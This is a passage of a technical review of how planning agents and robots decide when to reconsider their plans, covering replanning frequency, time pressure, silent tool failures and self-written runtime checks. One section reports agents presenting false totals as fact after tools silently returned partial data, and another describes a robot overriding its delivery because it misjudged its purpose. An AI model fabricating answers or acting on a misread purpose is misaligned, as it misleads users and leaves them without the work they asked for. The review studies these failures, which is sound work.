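In a simulation, the planner controlled a navy ship protecting four cargo ships from up to three hidden submarines. The penalty was 1 point for each move and 80 points for losing a cargo ship, twice as much as for losing the navy ship. Over 200 random maps, the planner lost fewer points on average than ships that followed fixed patrols or moved to protect a cargo ship after an attack. It also began to patrol although nobody had programmed it to. In one run, it stayed still because it estimated that there were no submarines, and changed its behaviour after two cargo ships came under attack at once.

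ARTUE's designers found that it did worse without its goal-reasoning component. McKenney and Ruml reply that an engine also stops working without its carburettor, which doesn't prove that every engine needs one.

Defenders of goal-driven autonomy can point out that McKenney and Ruml never ran their planner against a goal-driven system. They compared it with simple strategies similar to the baselines ARTUE's designers had used. The test also used a grid of only 49 squares, and the simulated world stood still while the planner worked. A real ship in a storm has less time to plan, and a rule such as "find shelter" may give a usable answer sooner than a search through imagined worlds.

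Another possible reply is that someone has to set the costs. Aha argued in 2018 that agents need to reason about goals when their operator isn't always available and nobody can specify in advance the right goal for every situation. McKenney and Ruml's method doesn't need a list of the right goals, but somebody still has to decide that a cargo ship is worth twice as much as a navy ship, and the planner will ignore anything the designers leave out of the costs.

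But that reply applies to both sides, because ARTUE's rules also can't produce a goal that its designers didn't provide for. A hospital robot would deliver warm vaccine under either design if nobody had told it that temperature matters. McKenney and Ruml make a good case that a separate goal component isn't always necessary, but their experiment doesn't show that a planner can replace one in larger problems or under time pressure.

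### Acting on the wrong purpose

A robot that monitors purpose can do harm if it has the purpose wrong. Suppose the hospital robot has learned from past trips that insulated boxes must arrive within 35 minutes. One day the box contains saline, which keeps at room temperature, and the clinic needs it urgently. A crowd delays the robot, so it takes the saline back to the pharmacy. A robot that checked only the preconditions would have delivered the saline late, but the clinic could still have used it.

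The experiments so far give little evidence of how often this would happen. Shaikh and Goodrich and Schneider studied people's priorities but didn't measure whether a robot did its job better by following them. The underwater and naval simulations measured results, but their software had the correct priorities from the start.

The robot could ask the pharmacist before turning back. If the answer takes two minutes, that uses two of the 15 spare minutes on a vaccine trip, so the robot should ask while it still has time. An underwater vehicle out of contact for weeks can't ask, so it has to rely on the values the scientists gave it before it left.

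## How often an agent should reconsider its plan

Many language-model agents reconsider before every action, in what developers call a "think, act, observe" loop, or ReAct. The model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then chooses one action. Returning each new observation to the planner before the next action is *eager monitoring*. Under *lazy monitoring*, the agent returns to the planner only when a trigger fires, usually because an action has failed.

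The best argument for the loop is that the agent can reconsider its plan after any observation, without waiting for a trigger. Every trigger is a guess, made in advance, about which events will matter. A language model that thinks about the whole task before each step could connect a broken lift or a crowded corridor to the vaccine without a rule for either. And for some tasks an agent can't plan far ahead. Someone tracing a fault in an unfamiliar program doesn't know which file to open second until they have read the first.

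The drawback is that the agent makes a fresh decision at every step, including the many where nothing has changed. How much that matters depends on how long a decision takes and how fast the world changes. Researchers first measured both effects in a very simple simulated world.

### Bold and cautious agents

Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, described a grid on which an agent moves tiles into holes to earn points. Holes, tiles and obstacles appear and disappear at rates the experimenter sets. They expected the best strategy for controlling deliberation to depend largely on the environment.

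Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested how often an agent should reconsider its plan in a simplified Tileworld, a grid where holes appear and vanish. Their bold agents finished a plan before reconsidering, and their cautious agents reconsidered at every step. Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time rethinking plans that still worked. Cautious agents did better on a fast-changing grid, where they soon gave up on a hole that had vanished. The longer planning took, the faster the grid had to change before caution was worthwhile.

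A simple calculation shows how the two factors combine. Suppose an agent reconsiders every T minutes, each reconsideration takes c minutes, and something defeats its plan once every m minutes on average. If it notices a defeated plan only when it reconsiders, it wastes about T/2 minutes each time. The loss per minute of work is then

c/T + T/(2m),

which is lowest when T = √(2cm). For a robot that takes 10 seconds to reconsider and whose plan fails about once an hour, the best interval is about four and a half minutes, and the robot loses about 7% of its time. Reconsidering after every 10 seconds of travel would double the length of each trip, while waiting 20 minutes would lose about 18%. If plans failed four times as often, the best interval would be half as long. If reconsidering took no time, the robot should do it constantly.

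Pollack later repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld. The agent also had to buy fuel, could build stockpiles, and earned more for matching a tile's shape to a hole, so it had more to think about. *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports results for 14 degrees of commitment and 11 speeds of change, with 51 runs for each combination. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every speed, and the difference was statistically significant at all speeds except the slowest and the fastest.

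As the world sped up, the advantage first grew and then shrank. Pollack attributes this to two opposing effects. In a faster world, time spent thinking does more damage, which favours commitment. But the agent also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so each missed opportunity matters more. At the highest speed, both agents scored so badly that their scores differed little.

In this version, unlike in Kinny and Georgeff's, cautious agents never outperformed committed ones. This may be because the filter Pollack tested includes an override. A committed agent with a good override can still notice change, so it has less to gain from reconsidering everything.

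### Full plans and single steps

The question of how often to replan arises again with language-model agents because each decision requires another run of a large model. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that plan one step at a time with agents that write a full plan and replan only when a tool call fails.

They point out that the two kinds of agent can use the same information. Write q for the question, a₁, a₂, … for the actions and o₁, o₂, … for their results. An agent that plans one step at a time chooses action t from

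q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁.

An agent with a full plan that fails at step k makes its new plan from

q, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ.

A full-plan agent and an agent that decides more often both have the whole history when they decide. The full-plan agent makes fewer decisions, so with a good enough trigger for replanning it should do as well with less computation.

Otani and colleagues tested this on about 3,000 questions of two kinds. Some required the agent to query a structured database of facts. For example, finding out whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees takes four tool calls. The other questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the researchers joined up to five of these questions into one task. They used four models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and Gemini-3-Flash) and gave both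 kinds of agent the same tools, examples and number of retries.

The two approaches scored within four percentage points of each other in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. In the other three, planning one step at a time lowered Gemini-3-Flash's score by 15.4 and 17.2 points on two of the database datasets and raised Qwen3's by 9.8 points on HotpotQA. Longer chains of tool calls made the questions harder for both approaches, usually by about the same amount.

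The step-by-step agent often repeated a failed call exactly, which may explain part of the difference for Gemini. The table shows how often each model repeated a failed call at least once on HotpotQA, along with its accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, full plan | Accuracy, single steps | Repeated a call, full plan | Repeated a call, single steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.2% | 60.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
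| GPT-5-mini | 60.5% | 59.3% | 6.3% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.7% | 61.5% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 54.5% | 51.9% | 5.9% | 45.5% |

In one case, Gemini had to find out which of two film directors had also worked as a writer and producer. Planning one step at a time, it searched for the first director's occupations, failed, reworded the search, failed again, then repeated the search word for word. When it had to write out a full plan of the remaining steps after each failure, it moved on to the other director and made its searches more specific. Otani and colleagues suggest that planning all the way to the goal encourages the model to change strategy.

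That explanation fits the example, but repetition alone can't explain much of the difference in accuracy. GPT-5-mini repeated calls nearly as often as Gemini on these questions but lost only 1.2 points. Qwen3 hardly ever repeated a call, yet it did much better with single steps. HotpotQA may suit single steps because the best wording for the next search depends on what the last one found. A full plan can insert an earlier answer into a later question, but it can't reword the question based on that answer.

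The savings also varied between datasets. Overall, step-by-step agents used two to three times as many tokens (words or parts of words that the model reads or writes) as agents that made full plans. Most of the extra tokens were input, because a step-by-step agent resends its tool descriptions to the model at every step. It used as much as 4.7 times as many tokens on a dataset with 27 tools, but less than twice as many on HotpotQA, which had two tools.

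However, full plans usually used more output tokens. With GPT-4.1-mini on HotpotQA, they used 31% fewer input tokens but about five times as many output tokens. If output costs four times as much per token as input, the saving falls to 19%. Otani and colleagues write that full plans reduced the output of both reasoning models, but their figures show a reduction only for GPT-5-mini.

The trigger in this experiment was a reported failure, meaning a tool call that returned no valid result, and the facts in the databases stayed the same while the agent worked. The researchers also tested less reliable tools by making them stricter about wording or limiting how many documents they could search. These tools returned nothing more often, which made the agent's work harder but also set off the trigger.

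Accuracy fell by similar amounts for both approaches in most of these tests. Gemini again did worse with single steps, losing 19.0 points on HotpotQA compared with 6.5 for full plans, while GPT-5-mini lost 6.7 points with full plans and gained 1.4 with single steps. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined tasks in stable settings and accept that single steps may be better for exploration. We can learn little from their results about an agent whose tools return outdated information without reporting an error.

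### Planning every few steps

An agent doesn't have to choose between planning at every step and waiting for a failure. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, propose that it should make a new plan when

V(new plan) − V(current plan) > C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise.

The left side is the improvement in expected future reward. C_tokens is the cost of the computation, and C_latency is the cost of the time it takes. The rule resembles Boutilier's break-even rule for checking a single condition, but applies to the whole plan.

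C_noise is less familiar. It represents the harm done by changing plans too often, as when an agent walks halfway to one place and then turns round for another. The paper models it as

C_noise = k × f × (1 − Q),

where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans from 0 to 1, and k sets the scale. An agent that made perfect plans could replan constantly without this penalty. One that makes mediocre plans should replan less, because each new plan is another chance to abandon a good one.

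The benefit of a new plan tends to rise as the old plan ages, and it may jump after a surprise. Vague plans last longer than detailed ones. In chess, a plan to control the centre can survive many moves by the opponent, but a specific sequence of moves may last for only one.

Paglieri and colleagues tested how planning frequency affects an agent's performance in two games. In one, the agent searches for a target in a network but can see only the nearby part. In the other, Crafter, it gathers materials, makes tools and tries to survive. Llama 3.3 70B did best in both games when it planned at an intermediate frequency. In the network game, an agent that planned before every move went back to the place it had just left more often than any other agent. Agents that never planned also backtracked a lot.

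The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose when to plan. They first had it imitate 1,024 runs of Crafter by the larger model, which planned every 2 to 12 steps. They then used reinforcement learning, which strengthened the behaviour that earned the smaller model more reward as it played the game.

| Agent playing Crafter | When it planned | Average reward | Output tokens |
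|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no extra training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, no extra training | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, no extra training | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, trained without plans | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, trained with plans | When it chose to | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The small model did slightly better than the best version of the large one while using 85% fewer tokens. But only the small model had been trained on the game, so it is fairer to compare it with the 8B model that went through the same two training stages without plans. In that comparison, planning raised the reward from 0.298 to 0.387.

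When the researchers told models to plan only when necessary, the models often planned at every step or not at all. With reinforcement learning but no imitation stage, the 8B model scored lower when it could plan (0.210) than when it couldn't (0.274). After both imitation and reinforcement learning, it would interrupt a job to find food when food ran low, then make a new plan to return to its work.

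The evidence for planning at an intermediate frequency is weaker than the evidence against planning at every step. For the 70B model in Crafter, planning every four steps gained only 0.036 over never planning and took about 20 times as much output. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the network game when it planned rarely or never. It also did badly in Crafter when it planned at every step, but this was partly because it confused the marker for a plan with other markers it had learned in training. The best frequency evidently depends on the model and the task, so a designer can't just copy the four-step interval from this experiment.

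The end of a subgoal is another natural time to reconsider. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, divided tasks on live websites into subgoals, such as filtering a list by price. A second model checked whether the agent had achieved each subgoal, and the agent could replan once if it failed repeatedly. The agent completed substantially more tasks as a result. This method doesn't need an error message to trigger replanning, but it depends on the second model's judgement.

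### Thinking while the world changes

In both of Paglieri and colleagues' games, the world stops while the agent thinks, so C_latency is zero. The loop's main advantage also depends on this pause, because if the world keeps moving, the model can't use an observation that arrives while it is thinking until it finishes.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar and other apps, where time passes and messages can arrive while the agent thinks. In one task, the agent has to ask several colleagues who is ordering a cab, and order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. The agents use a ReAct loop, and the software adds any waiting notifications to the model's input before each decision.

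GPT-5 can run at several levels of reasoning, and the higher levels take longer. The table shows the percentage of tasks it completed at three levels.

| GPT-5's reasoning level | Long sequences of actions | Tasks with time limits |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

More reasoning made the model much better at long tasks but worse at urgent ones. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting thinking time, GPT-5's score at the highest level rose from 0.0% to 34.4% on tasks with time limits, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. The models could often work out what to do, but not soon enough. They still failed most of these tasks when thinking time wasn't counted. Some tasks require several actions at nearly the same moment, which an agent that makes one tool call at a time can't manage.

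These scores are out of date as a measure of what agents can do, because the entries on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* all date from September 2025 and models have improved greatly since. A faster model reduces the delay at each step, but thinking longer can still make it late when conditions change about as fast as it works. Froger and colleagues recommend that agents think briefly about routine steps and longer about difficult ones.

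In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of time pressure and difficulty using three games: crossing a busy road, steering a growing snake towards food, and cooking with a partner. The game advanced each time the agent had generated a certain number of tokens, even if it had not chosen an action. They scored each agent from 0 to 1.

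An agent that reasoned at length and then carried out a plan of several moves scored 0.92 with plenty of time and 0.05 under the most time pressure. In one game, the snake moved while the agent was planning, so the plan crashed it into a wall. An agent that made a quick decision at every step kept up with the game, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder. It went straight for the nearest food and trapped itself.

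The AgileThinker system runs two models at once. One plans without interruption while the other chooses each move within the time limit, using the latest state of the game and whatever the planner has written so far. Its score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 under time pressure and from 0.88 to 0.50 as the games got harder. Cutting off a reasoning model when time ran out didn't work, because it usually hadn't yet chosen a move.

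A designer still has to decide how much time each of AgileThinker's two models gets. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead trained a single small model to make that trade-off in Snake and in Frogger, another road-crossing game. They call reasoning from an outdated observation the *stale state problem*. To reduce it, they added each new observation to the model's input while the model was still reasoning, so it could revise its decision before acting.

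They also trained the model in games that kept moving, and gradually increased the speed. The table shows its average reward in Snake as they added each part of the method. Fewer tokens between updates means a faster game.

| Training method | 200 tokens per update | 100 tokens per update | 50 tokens per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the agent | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Game keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
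| New observations during reasoning added | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradual increase in speed added | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Seeing new observations early helped the model considerably in the slowest of these games, but helped little in the faster ones until the model had also practised at gradually increasing speeds. An agent may therefore need to learn how to use new information in the time available, as well as receive it promptly.

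Across both games, the full method beat AgileThinker and agents trained in environments that pause until they act. It also beat a model trained to act without reasoning, even at high speeds, so reasoning still helped under time pressure. The gains were smaller on a version of Snake that the model hadn't trained on, where its reward at the highest speed was 0.60. Both games are also much simpler than a hospital, where a single update might require the robot to interpret a camera image or a long message.

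### Checking often and replanning rarely

The experiments so far mostly treat looking at an observation and making a new plan as one decision. A robot can separate them by running a quick check on everything it sees and calling the planner only if the check finds a problem. The filter override that Bratman and colleagues proposed in 1988 was meant to work this way, and so was monitoring by regression.

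*Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (Vijayakumar, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a robot arm whose actions are planned by a model that processes text and images. In one task, the arm has to put groceries in a cupboard and mugs in a container with a lid. Opening the container may reveal something inside that wasn't visible before. The plan may then be incomplete, but a trigger based on failure wouldn't fire, because the opening action succeeded.

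Their system, Robust-TAMP, makes three decisions.

1. **If:** It replans when a new object needs handling that the plan doesn't include, or when an irrelevant object is in the way. It moves a phone that is lying where a mug has to go, and ignores the same phone elsewhere.
2. **When:** While the model works out a correction, the arm continues with any actions that the correction can't affect. It can go on putting groceries away while the model decides what to do about the phone.
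3. **Where:** Urgent corrections go to the front of the remaining plan. Others go later, and the rest of the plan stays in the same order.

In 140 simulated trials, the robot completed 92.1% of the tasks with Robust-TAMP, compared with 45.0% with Inner Monologue, the best of four other systems. Inner Monologue feeds the results of earlier actions back to the model as it decides what to do next. It called the model 15 times per trial and took about 21 minutes, while Robust-TAMP called it 3.8 times and took seven and a half minutes.

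Those figures overstate how much of the advantage comes from deciding when to replan. On the tasks that involved cooking meat on a grill, adding worked examples to the model's instructions raised Robust-TAMP's success rate from 22% to 88%. The kitchen tasks used no worked examples, which makes the systems easier to compare, and there Robust-TAMP succeeded in 94.4% of trials and Inner Monologue in 64.4%.

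Changing one part of the system at a time shows the effect of each part more clearly. The researchers did this in 40 kitchen trials and 30 grill trials for each version.

| Version of Robust-TAMP | Kitchen success | Grill success | Model calls per kitchen trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.0% | 86.7% | 4.2 |
| Replans for every new object | 95.0% | 76.7% | 5.5 |
| Rewrites the whole remaining plan | 75.0% | 56.7% | 3.9 |
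| Puts every correction at the end | 52.5% | 30.0% | 6.5 |
| Stops moving while the model plans | 92.5% | 66.7% | 4.5 |

Replanning for every new object added calls without completing more tasks. On the grill it completed three fewer, which could be chance with only 30 trials. Rewriting the rest of the plan did much more harm. The model can then spoil steps that were already correct, the kind of instability Paglieri and colleagues describe. How much of the plan an agent rewrites can therefore matter more than how often it replans.

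Continuing to work during planning saved little time. In the kitchen, the average wait for a correction fell only from 127 seconds to 118, because the arm often ran out of unaffected actions before the model finished planning.

The quick check also depends on knowing what the task requires. The designers defined which objects were relevant and where each one belonged, so the system could recognise a misplaced mug without calling the model. A robot with a vaguer instruction, such as "tidy the kitchen", might have to call the model to find out whether an object was relevant, so the check would lose much of its advantage. The simulator also reported exactly which objects were visible. Nothing in these scenes moved unless the robot moved it, and every surprise was an object that came into view when the robot opened or shifted something.

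## Whether a change shows itself as a failure

Otani and colleagues found that agents that replanned only after a failed tool call did about as well as agents that decided one step at a time, but the facts in their tests never changed. In a changing world, replanning only after a failure works only if a broken assumption makes an action fail in a way software can detect. If the lift stops, the robot can't ride it, and the failed action triggers replanning. But a crowd can delay the robot for 20 minutes without making any action fail, so the robot keeps to its plan and the vaccine arrives warm.

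A *silent change* stops the plan from working, but no action reports an error. Lazy monitoring can't respond to it, because no error triggers the monitoring. With eager monitoring, the planner can notice the change, but only if the observations contain some sign of it. The sign may be obvious, like a negative stock level, or it may be a wrong number that looks normal. Sometimes every observation is correct, and the only sign is that something has stopped happening.

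### Obviously wrong results

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested how agents handle obviously wrong results, using a benchmark called ToolMaze. It has 270 simulated tools, for jobs such as booking flights and looking up share prices, and 400 tasks at four levels of difficulty. At the lowest level, a task is a single chain of tool calls with no alternatives. At the second, another tool or a short sequence can replace one of the calls. At the third, whole sequences can replace each other. The highest level combines several such choices in a longer task.

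The researchers decided in advance which tool would fail in each task and what false response it would give, so every model faced the same fault. If several tools could do the same job, they applied the fault to whichever one the agent called first, so the agent couldn't avoid it by luck. A transient fault affected only the first call, so trying again worked. A permanent fault affected every call to that tool, so the agent had to find another route or, if there wasn't one, stop and report the problem.

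An explicit fault returned an error message, such as "service unavailable". An implicit fault returned a response in the normal format with false contents, such as a negative price or a completed booking with no confirmation number. Zhu and colleagues required the false contents to be recognizable as false by common sense or simple logic, without looking anything up.

They measured how often agents completed the task and, among runs that met the fault, how often agents recovered by retrying, rerouting or stopping as appropriate. They also scored wasted effort. If c is the number of calls the agent made from the fault onwards and c* is the fewest that would have been enough, the cost of a successful run is

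1 − c*/c,

and the cost of a failed run is 1. An agent that needed four calls and made five would score 0.2.

The table shows the percentage of tasks GPT-5.5 completed, as listed in *DynaWeave* (2026). In the "warned" runs, the prompt included a warning that tools might fail and instructions to consider whether results made sense and to stop if no tool could do a required step.

| Model | No fault | Error, transient | Error, permanent | False result, transient | False result, permanent |
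|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00% | 49.00% | 27.00% | 5.75% | 6.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | – | 75.50% | 39.50% | 27.75% | 25.25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25% | 59.75% | 30.00% | 6.75% | 9.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | – | 65.25% | 42.50% | 43.25% | 34.00% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.00% | 67.25% | 26.75% | 16.75% | 14.00% |

These agents could read every result before choosing their next action, but eager monitoring was not enough. With the warning, Claude succeeded almost as often as normal when an error cleared after one call, but it still failed about three-quarters of the tasks with false results.

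The warning may have improved results partly by permitting agents to stop. On single-chain tasks with a permanently false result, stopping is the only correct response, but the standard prompt doesn't include that option. Gemini's success on these tasks rose from 5% to 54% with the warning. But the warning also seems to have helped Gemini notice faults, because its success rose from 2% to 41% on single-chain tasks with a transient false result, where the agent had to notice the problem and call the tool again.

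A failed task doesn't prove that the agent missed the fault. The agent may have noticed it and carried on, as one did in one of the paper's example runs.

### Larger and later models

Zhu and colleagues found that, among six models with downloadable weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.85 percentage points in success when there were no faults, but only 4.88 points in recovery from faults. They conclude that recovery is a separate ability that may need its own training. Six models is a small sample for that conclusion, and the models came from several developers, so differences in training may explain some of the pattern.

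In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) gave newer models 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks, all with implicit faults. Qwen 3.7 Max and MiniMax M3 each completed only five. The researchers then added a detector that had learned from normal runs what each tool's results look like, for example that a price is always positive. When a result broke one of these rules, the detector attached a notice naming the problem and listing other tools that could help. Across two Qwen and two DeepSeek models, completion rose from 10.9% to 28.1%.

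In a follow-up test, notices without the list of tools gave no improvement, which suggests that the agents had trouble choosing what to do next as well as spotting the fault. The detector was limited to the kinds of rule it could learn. Among faults modelled on real incidents, it caught 25 of 30 that affected structured values such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 hidden in plausible text.

An agent can also recover without noticing anything. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested sending every call twice and using the second response. With this method, seven open models succeeded 60.4% of the time on ToolMaze tasks with transient false results, more than with the paper's own detection system. But the method also repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run, and it doesn't help when the second response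 is as wrong as the first.

### Wrong results that look right

After a hospital lift is retired, its status page will probably keep displaying "in service" because nobody has updated it. Common sense can't detect that error as it could a reported temperature of −50°C, so ToolMaze probably understates how hard silent changes are to notice.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) used less obvious faults, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing. Six models worked through 24 tasks, and another model judged each agent's reaction from its next words. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% with a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% with nothing wrong. A plausible wrong value raised that rate by 32 percentage points over trials with nothing wrong, about half the increase from an explicit error.

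Models that reason at length before acting noticed 9.3 points less often than similar models that don't. They changed their plans more often but recovered no better. Kraishan also asked one pair of models to check each result, which made no difference. The warning in ToolMaze probably worked better because the false results there contradicted common sense, so an agent that looked for a problem could find one.

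Incomplete data is especially easy to accept. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes an agent that had to add up a company's revenue from a file. The tool returned half the rows without an error, and the agent reported a total of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Across 2,100 runs with faults, four agents gave false answers as fact in 38.3% of the runs with partial data. When the tool denied access, they did so in 15.3% of runs, and in 78.1% they failed without giving a false answer. The rate for partial data is probably too low, because the fault didn't change the result in more than a quarter of those runs.

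Checking a plausible number takes more information. Dip and colleagues asked agents how many records in a catalogue matched two or three conditions. The catalogue's API, which programs use to request data, sometimes ignored a condition and returned a count that was too high. When this happened, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna gave wrong counts in 89.4%, 62.3% and 59.0% of runs.

The researchers' system, SilentGuard, makes extra queries and compares the answers. Suppose the agent wants the number of human blood samples. If the API works correctly, then

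N(human, blood) + N(human, not blood) = N(human).

With 120 human samples, 30 of them blood, this gives 30 + 90 = 120. If the API ignores the condition about blood, both counts on the left are 120 and their sum is 240. The extra queries therefore let software detect a fault that would otherwise go unnoticed.

Dip and colleagues also show that the queries supply information missing from the original result. When a second model judged results without the queries, 70.8% of answers were wrong, even when the software withheld every result that model rejected. With the queries, 6.1% were wrong. SilentGuard, which needs no second model, left 1.7% of answers wrong for seven open models and at most 1.4% for the GPT-5.6 models.

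Agents using SilentGuard mostly replied that they couldn't determine the count, and the open models' correct answers under faults fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. SilentGuard also can't detect a fault that keeps the sums consistent. On six new kinds of fault, it reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

### Programs that run without the agent

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) studies an extreme form of lazy monitoring. An agent writes a program to do a job, the program runs without a language model, and the agent returns only if something raises an alarm.

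They used five kinds of task. Two were the arcade games Kangaroo and Seaquest; in Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers. The third was a survival game called Craftax. The fourth was running a simulated online service by adding and removing servers, and the fifth was compiling a daily report from simulated apps in a test environment called AppWorld. Most of the results are for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, using the model gpt-6.1-sol. The experiment had five steps.

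1. The agent wrote a program, studied its failures and improved it. In some versions it also had to write checks on the conditions its rules relied on. Nothing in this process rewarded checks for catching failures.
2. The researchers changed the environment, for example by making new servers take 15 minutes to start instead of three. Separate AI sessions that hadn't seen the programs designed most of the changes.
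3. They ran each program ten times under each change, and counted it as failing if its average score fell below half the original.
4. They recorded whether the program's checks raised an alarm in at least half of those runs. In most of the tasks, an alarm required a check to find its condition false at least three times, and more often than it found it true.
5. They called the agent back for each failure, whether or not there had been an alarm, and didn't tell it what had changed. A repair counted if it brought the score back to at least half the original.

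Because detection and repair are measured on the same failures, the researchers could calculate what they call the detection gap:

gap = failures missed but then repaired ÷ all failures.

They also compared the agent's checks with two simple alternatives. The *outcome rule* raises an alarm when a program's successes in a run fall below half their normal average. The *general monitor* learns the usual ranges of many recorded quantities from 20 normal runs and raises an alarm when a quantity leaves its range. The table shows the results for Codex programs that contained checks.

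| Task | Failures | Missed by program's checks | Missed by outcome rule | Missed by general monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Online service | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld report | 28 | 89% | – | 61% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The outcome rule has no figure for AppWorld because the program can't determine whether its report is correct. Some of the other percentages are very uncertain. In Kangaroo, for example, the 95% interval for the program's checks runs from 13% to 91%. The AppWorld result is better supported, because 16 new Codex programs missed 95% of 112 failures in a repeat of the test.

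Once called, Codex repaired most of the failures that had raised no alarm: 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in the online service and all 55 in AppWorld. Those totals include programs written without checks. Among programs with checks, the detection gap was 48% in Seaquest, 64% in the online service and 89% in AppWorld. Weaker models had smaller gaps in the online service, about 10% for Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B, but only because their repairs usually failed.

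### Why the checks stayed silent

One Codex program for Seaquest included a check that the number of divers on board rises when the submarine reaches a diver. The researchers then made divers swim away from the submarine. The submarine never reached one, so the check never had anything to test. Rescues fell from 3.6 per run to none, and the program raised no alarm in any of the ten runs.

A hospital robot could have the same problem if it checks that it is upstairs only when it leaves the lift. If the lift never arrives, the check never runs, because the designer has tested only what happens after the robot gets in.

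Cao and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping the programs fixed and adding checks on other recorded quantities, such as how often the number of divers on board changes. When they chose quantities known to reveal the change, the share of failures missed fell from 52% to 4% in Seaquest, from 65% to 4% in the online service and from 48% to 20% in Kangaroo. Checking the same number of unrelated quantities made almost no difference. Choosing the revealing quantities required knowing what had changed, but checking 32 quantities picked at random worked about as well, missing 4%, 4% and 15% of failures.

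The original checks caught more failures when the researchers also monitored how often each one applied. In Seaquest, an alarm based on how often each check found its condition false missed 61% of failures. Adding how often each check found its condition true reduced that to 15%, with a similar rate of false alarms. The diver check would then have revealed the problem because it stopped applying. The researchers chose these settings using the same failures, so 15% is optimistic. With the settings fixed, the method missed 11% to 20% of failures for other groups of Codex programs and 48% for programs by six other models.

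### Telling the agent what its checks are for

In most of the tasks, the original instructions didn't mention that the program would later run on its own. For new Codex programs, the researchers added a paragraph explaining that nobody would be watching and that only a failed check could call the agent back. Misses fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld.

All 16 of the new Seaquest programs included a deadline for the next rescue, while none of the programs with standard instructions did. Without these deadlines, the new programs would have missed 70% of failures, so their other checks were no better than before. A deadline detects when an expected event hasn't happened, and it checks whether the program is achieving its purpose rather than whether the conditions for individual steps hold.

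Codex couldn't use this method in AppWorld, where the program gets no feedback on whether its report is right, so it compared different ways of getting the same information. For example, a program would request a filtered list from an app, then filter the complete list itself and check whether the two matched. SilentGuard's sums work on the same principle, although the researchers designed that comparison, while Codex came up with its own.

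Before running these tests, Cao and colleagues predicted in writing that Codex would still miss many failures even when it knew what the checks were for. They were wrong, which makes it less likely that they designed the test to produce this result. But the paragraph didn't work for every model. In AppWorld, programs by three open models still missed 84%, 87% and 100% of failures. The researchers tried the paragraph only in Seaquest and AppWorld, and they didn't test an improvement process that rewarded programs for detecting failures.

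### Alarms about harmless changes

The general monitor missed few failures in Seaquest, Kangaroo and the online service, but it reacted to changes of every kind. When a program still worked after a change, the monitor raised an alarm in 69% of cases in Seaquest, 58% in Kangaroo and 52% in the online service. The outcome rule raised one in 11% of such cases in Seaquest and in none in the other two.

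This matters more when most changes are harmless. Suppose one change in ten makes a Seaquest program fail. Of all changes, 9.5% would make the program fail and trigger the general monitor, and another 62.1% would trigger it even though the program still worked. Only 13% of the monitor's alarms would be for real failures, compared with 48% for the outcome rule.

Asking the agent to monitor everything made the problem worse. The researchers told Codex to write a separate monitor that recorded every kind of object and the range of every number. The monitor missed no failures in Seaquest but raised alarms in 99.8% of runs where nothing had changed.

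Whether false alarms are worth accepting depends on how much is lost to each one. Cao and colleagues estimated this for the online service by combining recorded runs into ten-day periods, each with a change before the fourth day. They scored each period against the same program in an unchanged environment. Some changes were harmless, and an alarm could call the agent once.

| What calls the agent | Share of normal performance | Periods with a call | After charging one day's work per call |
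|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.63 | 0% | 0.63 |
| Program's checks | 0.74 | 42% | 0.70 |
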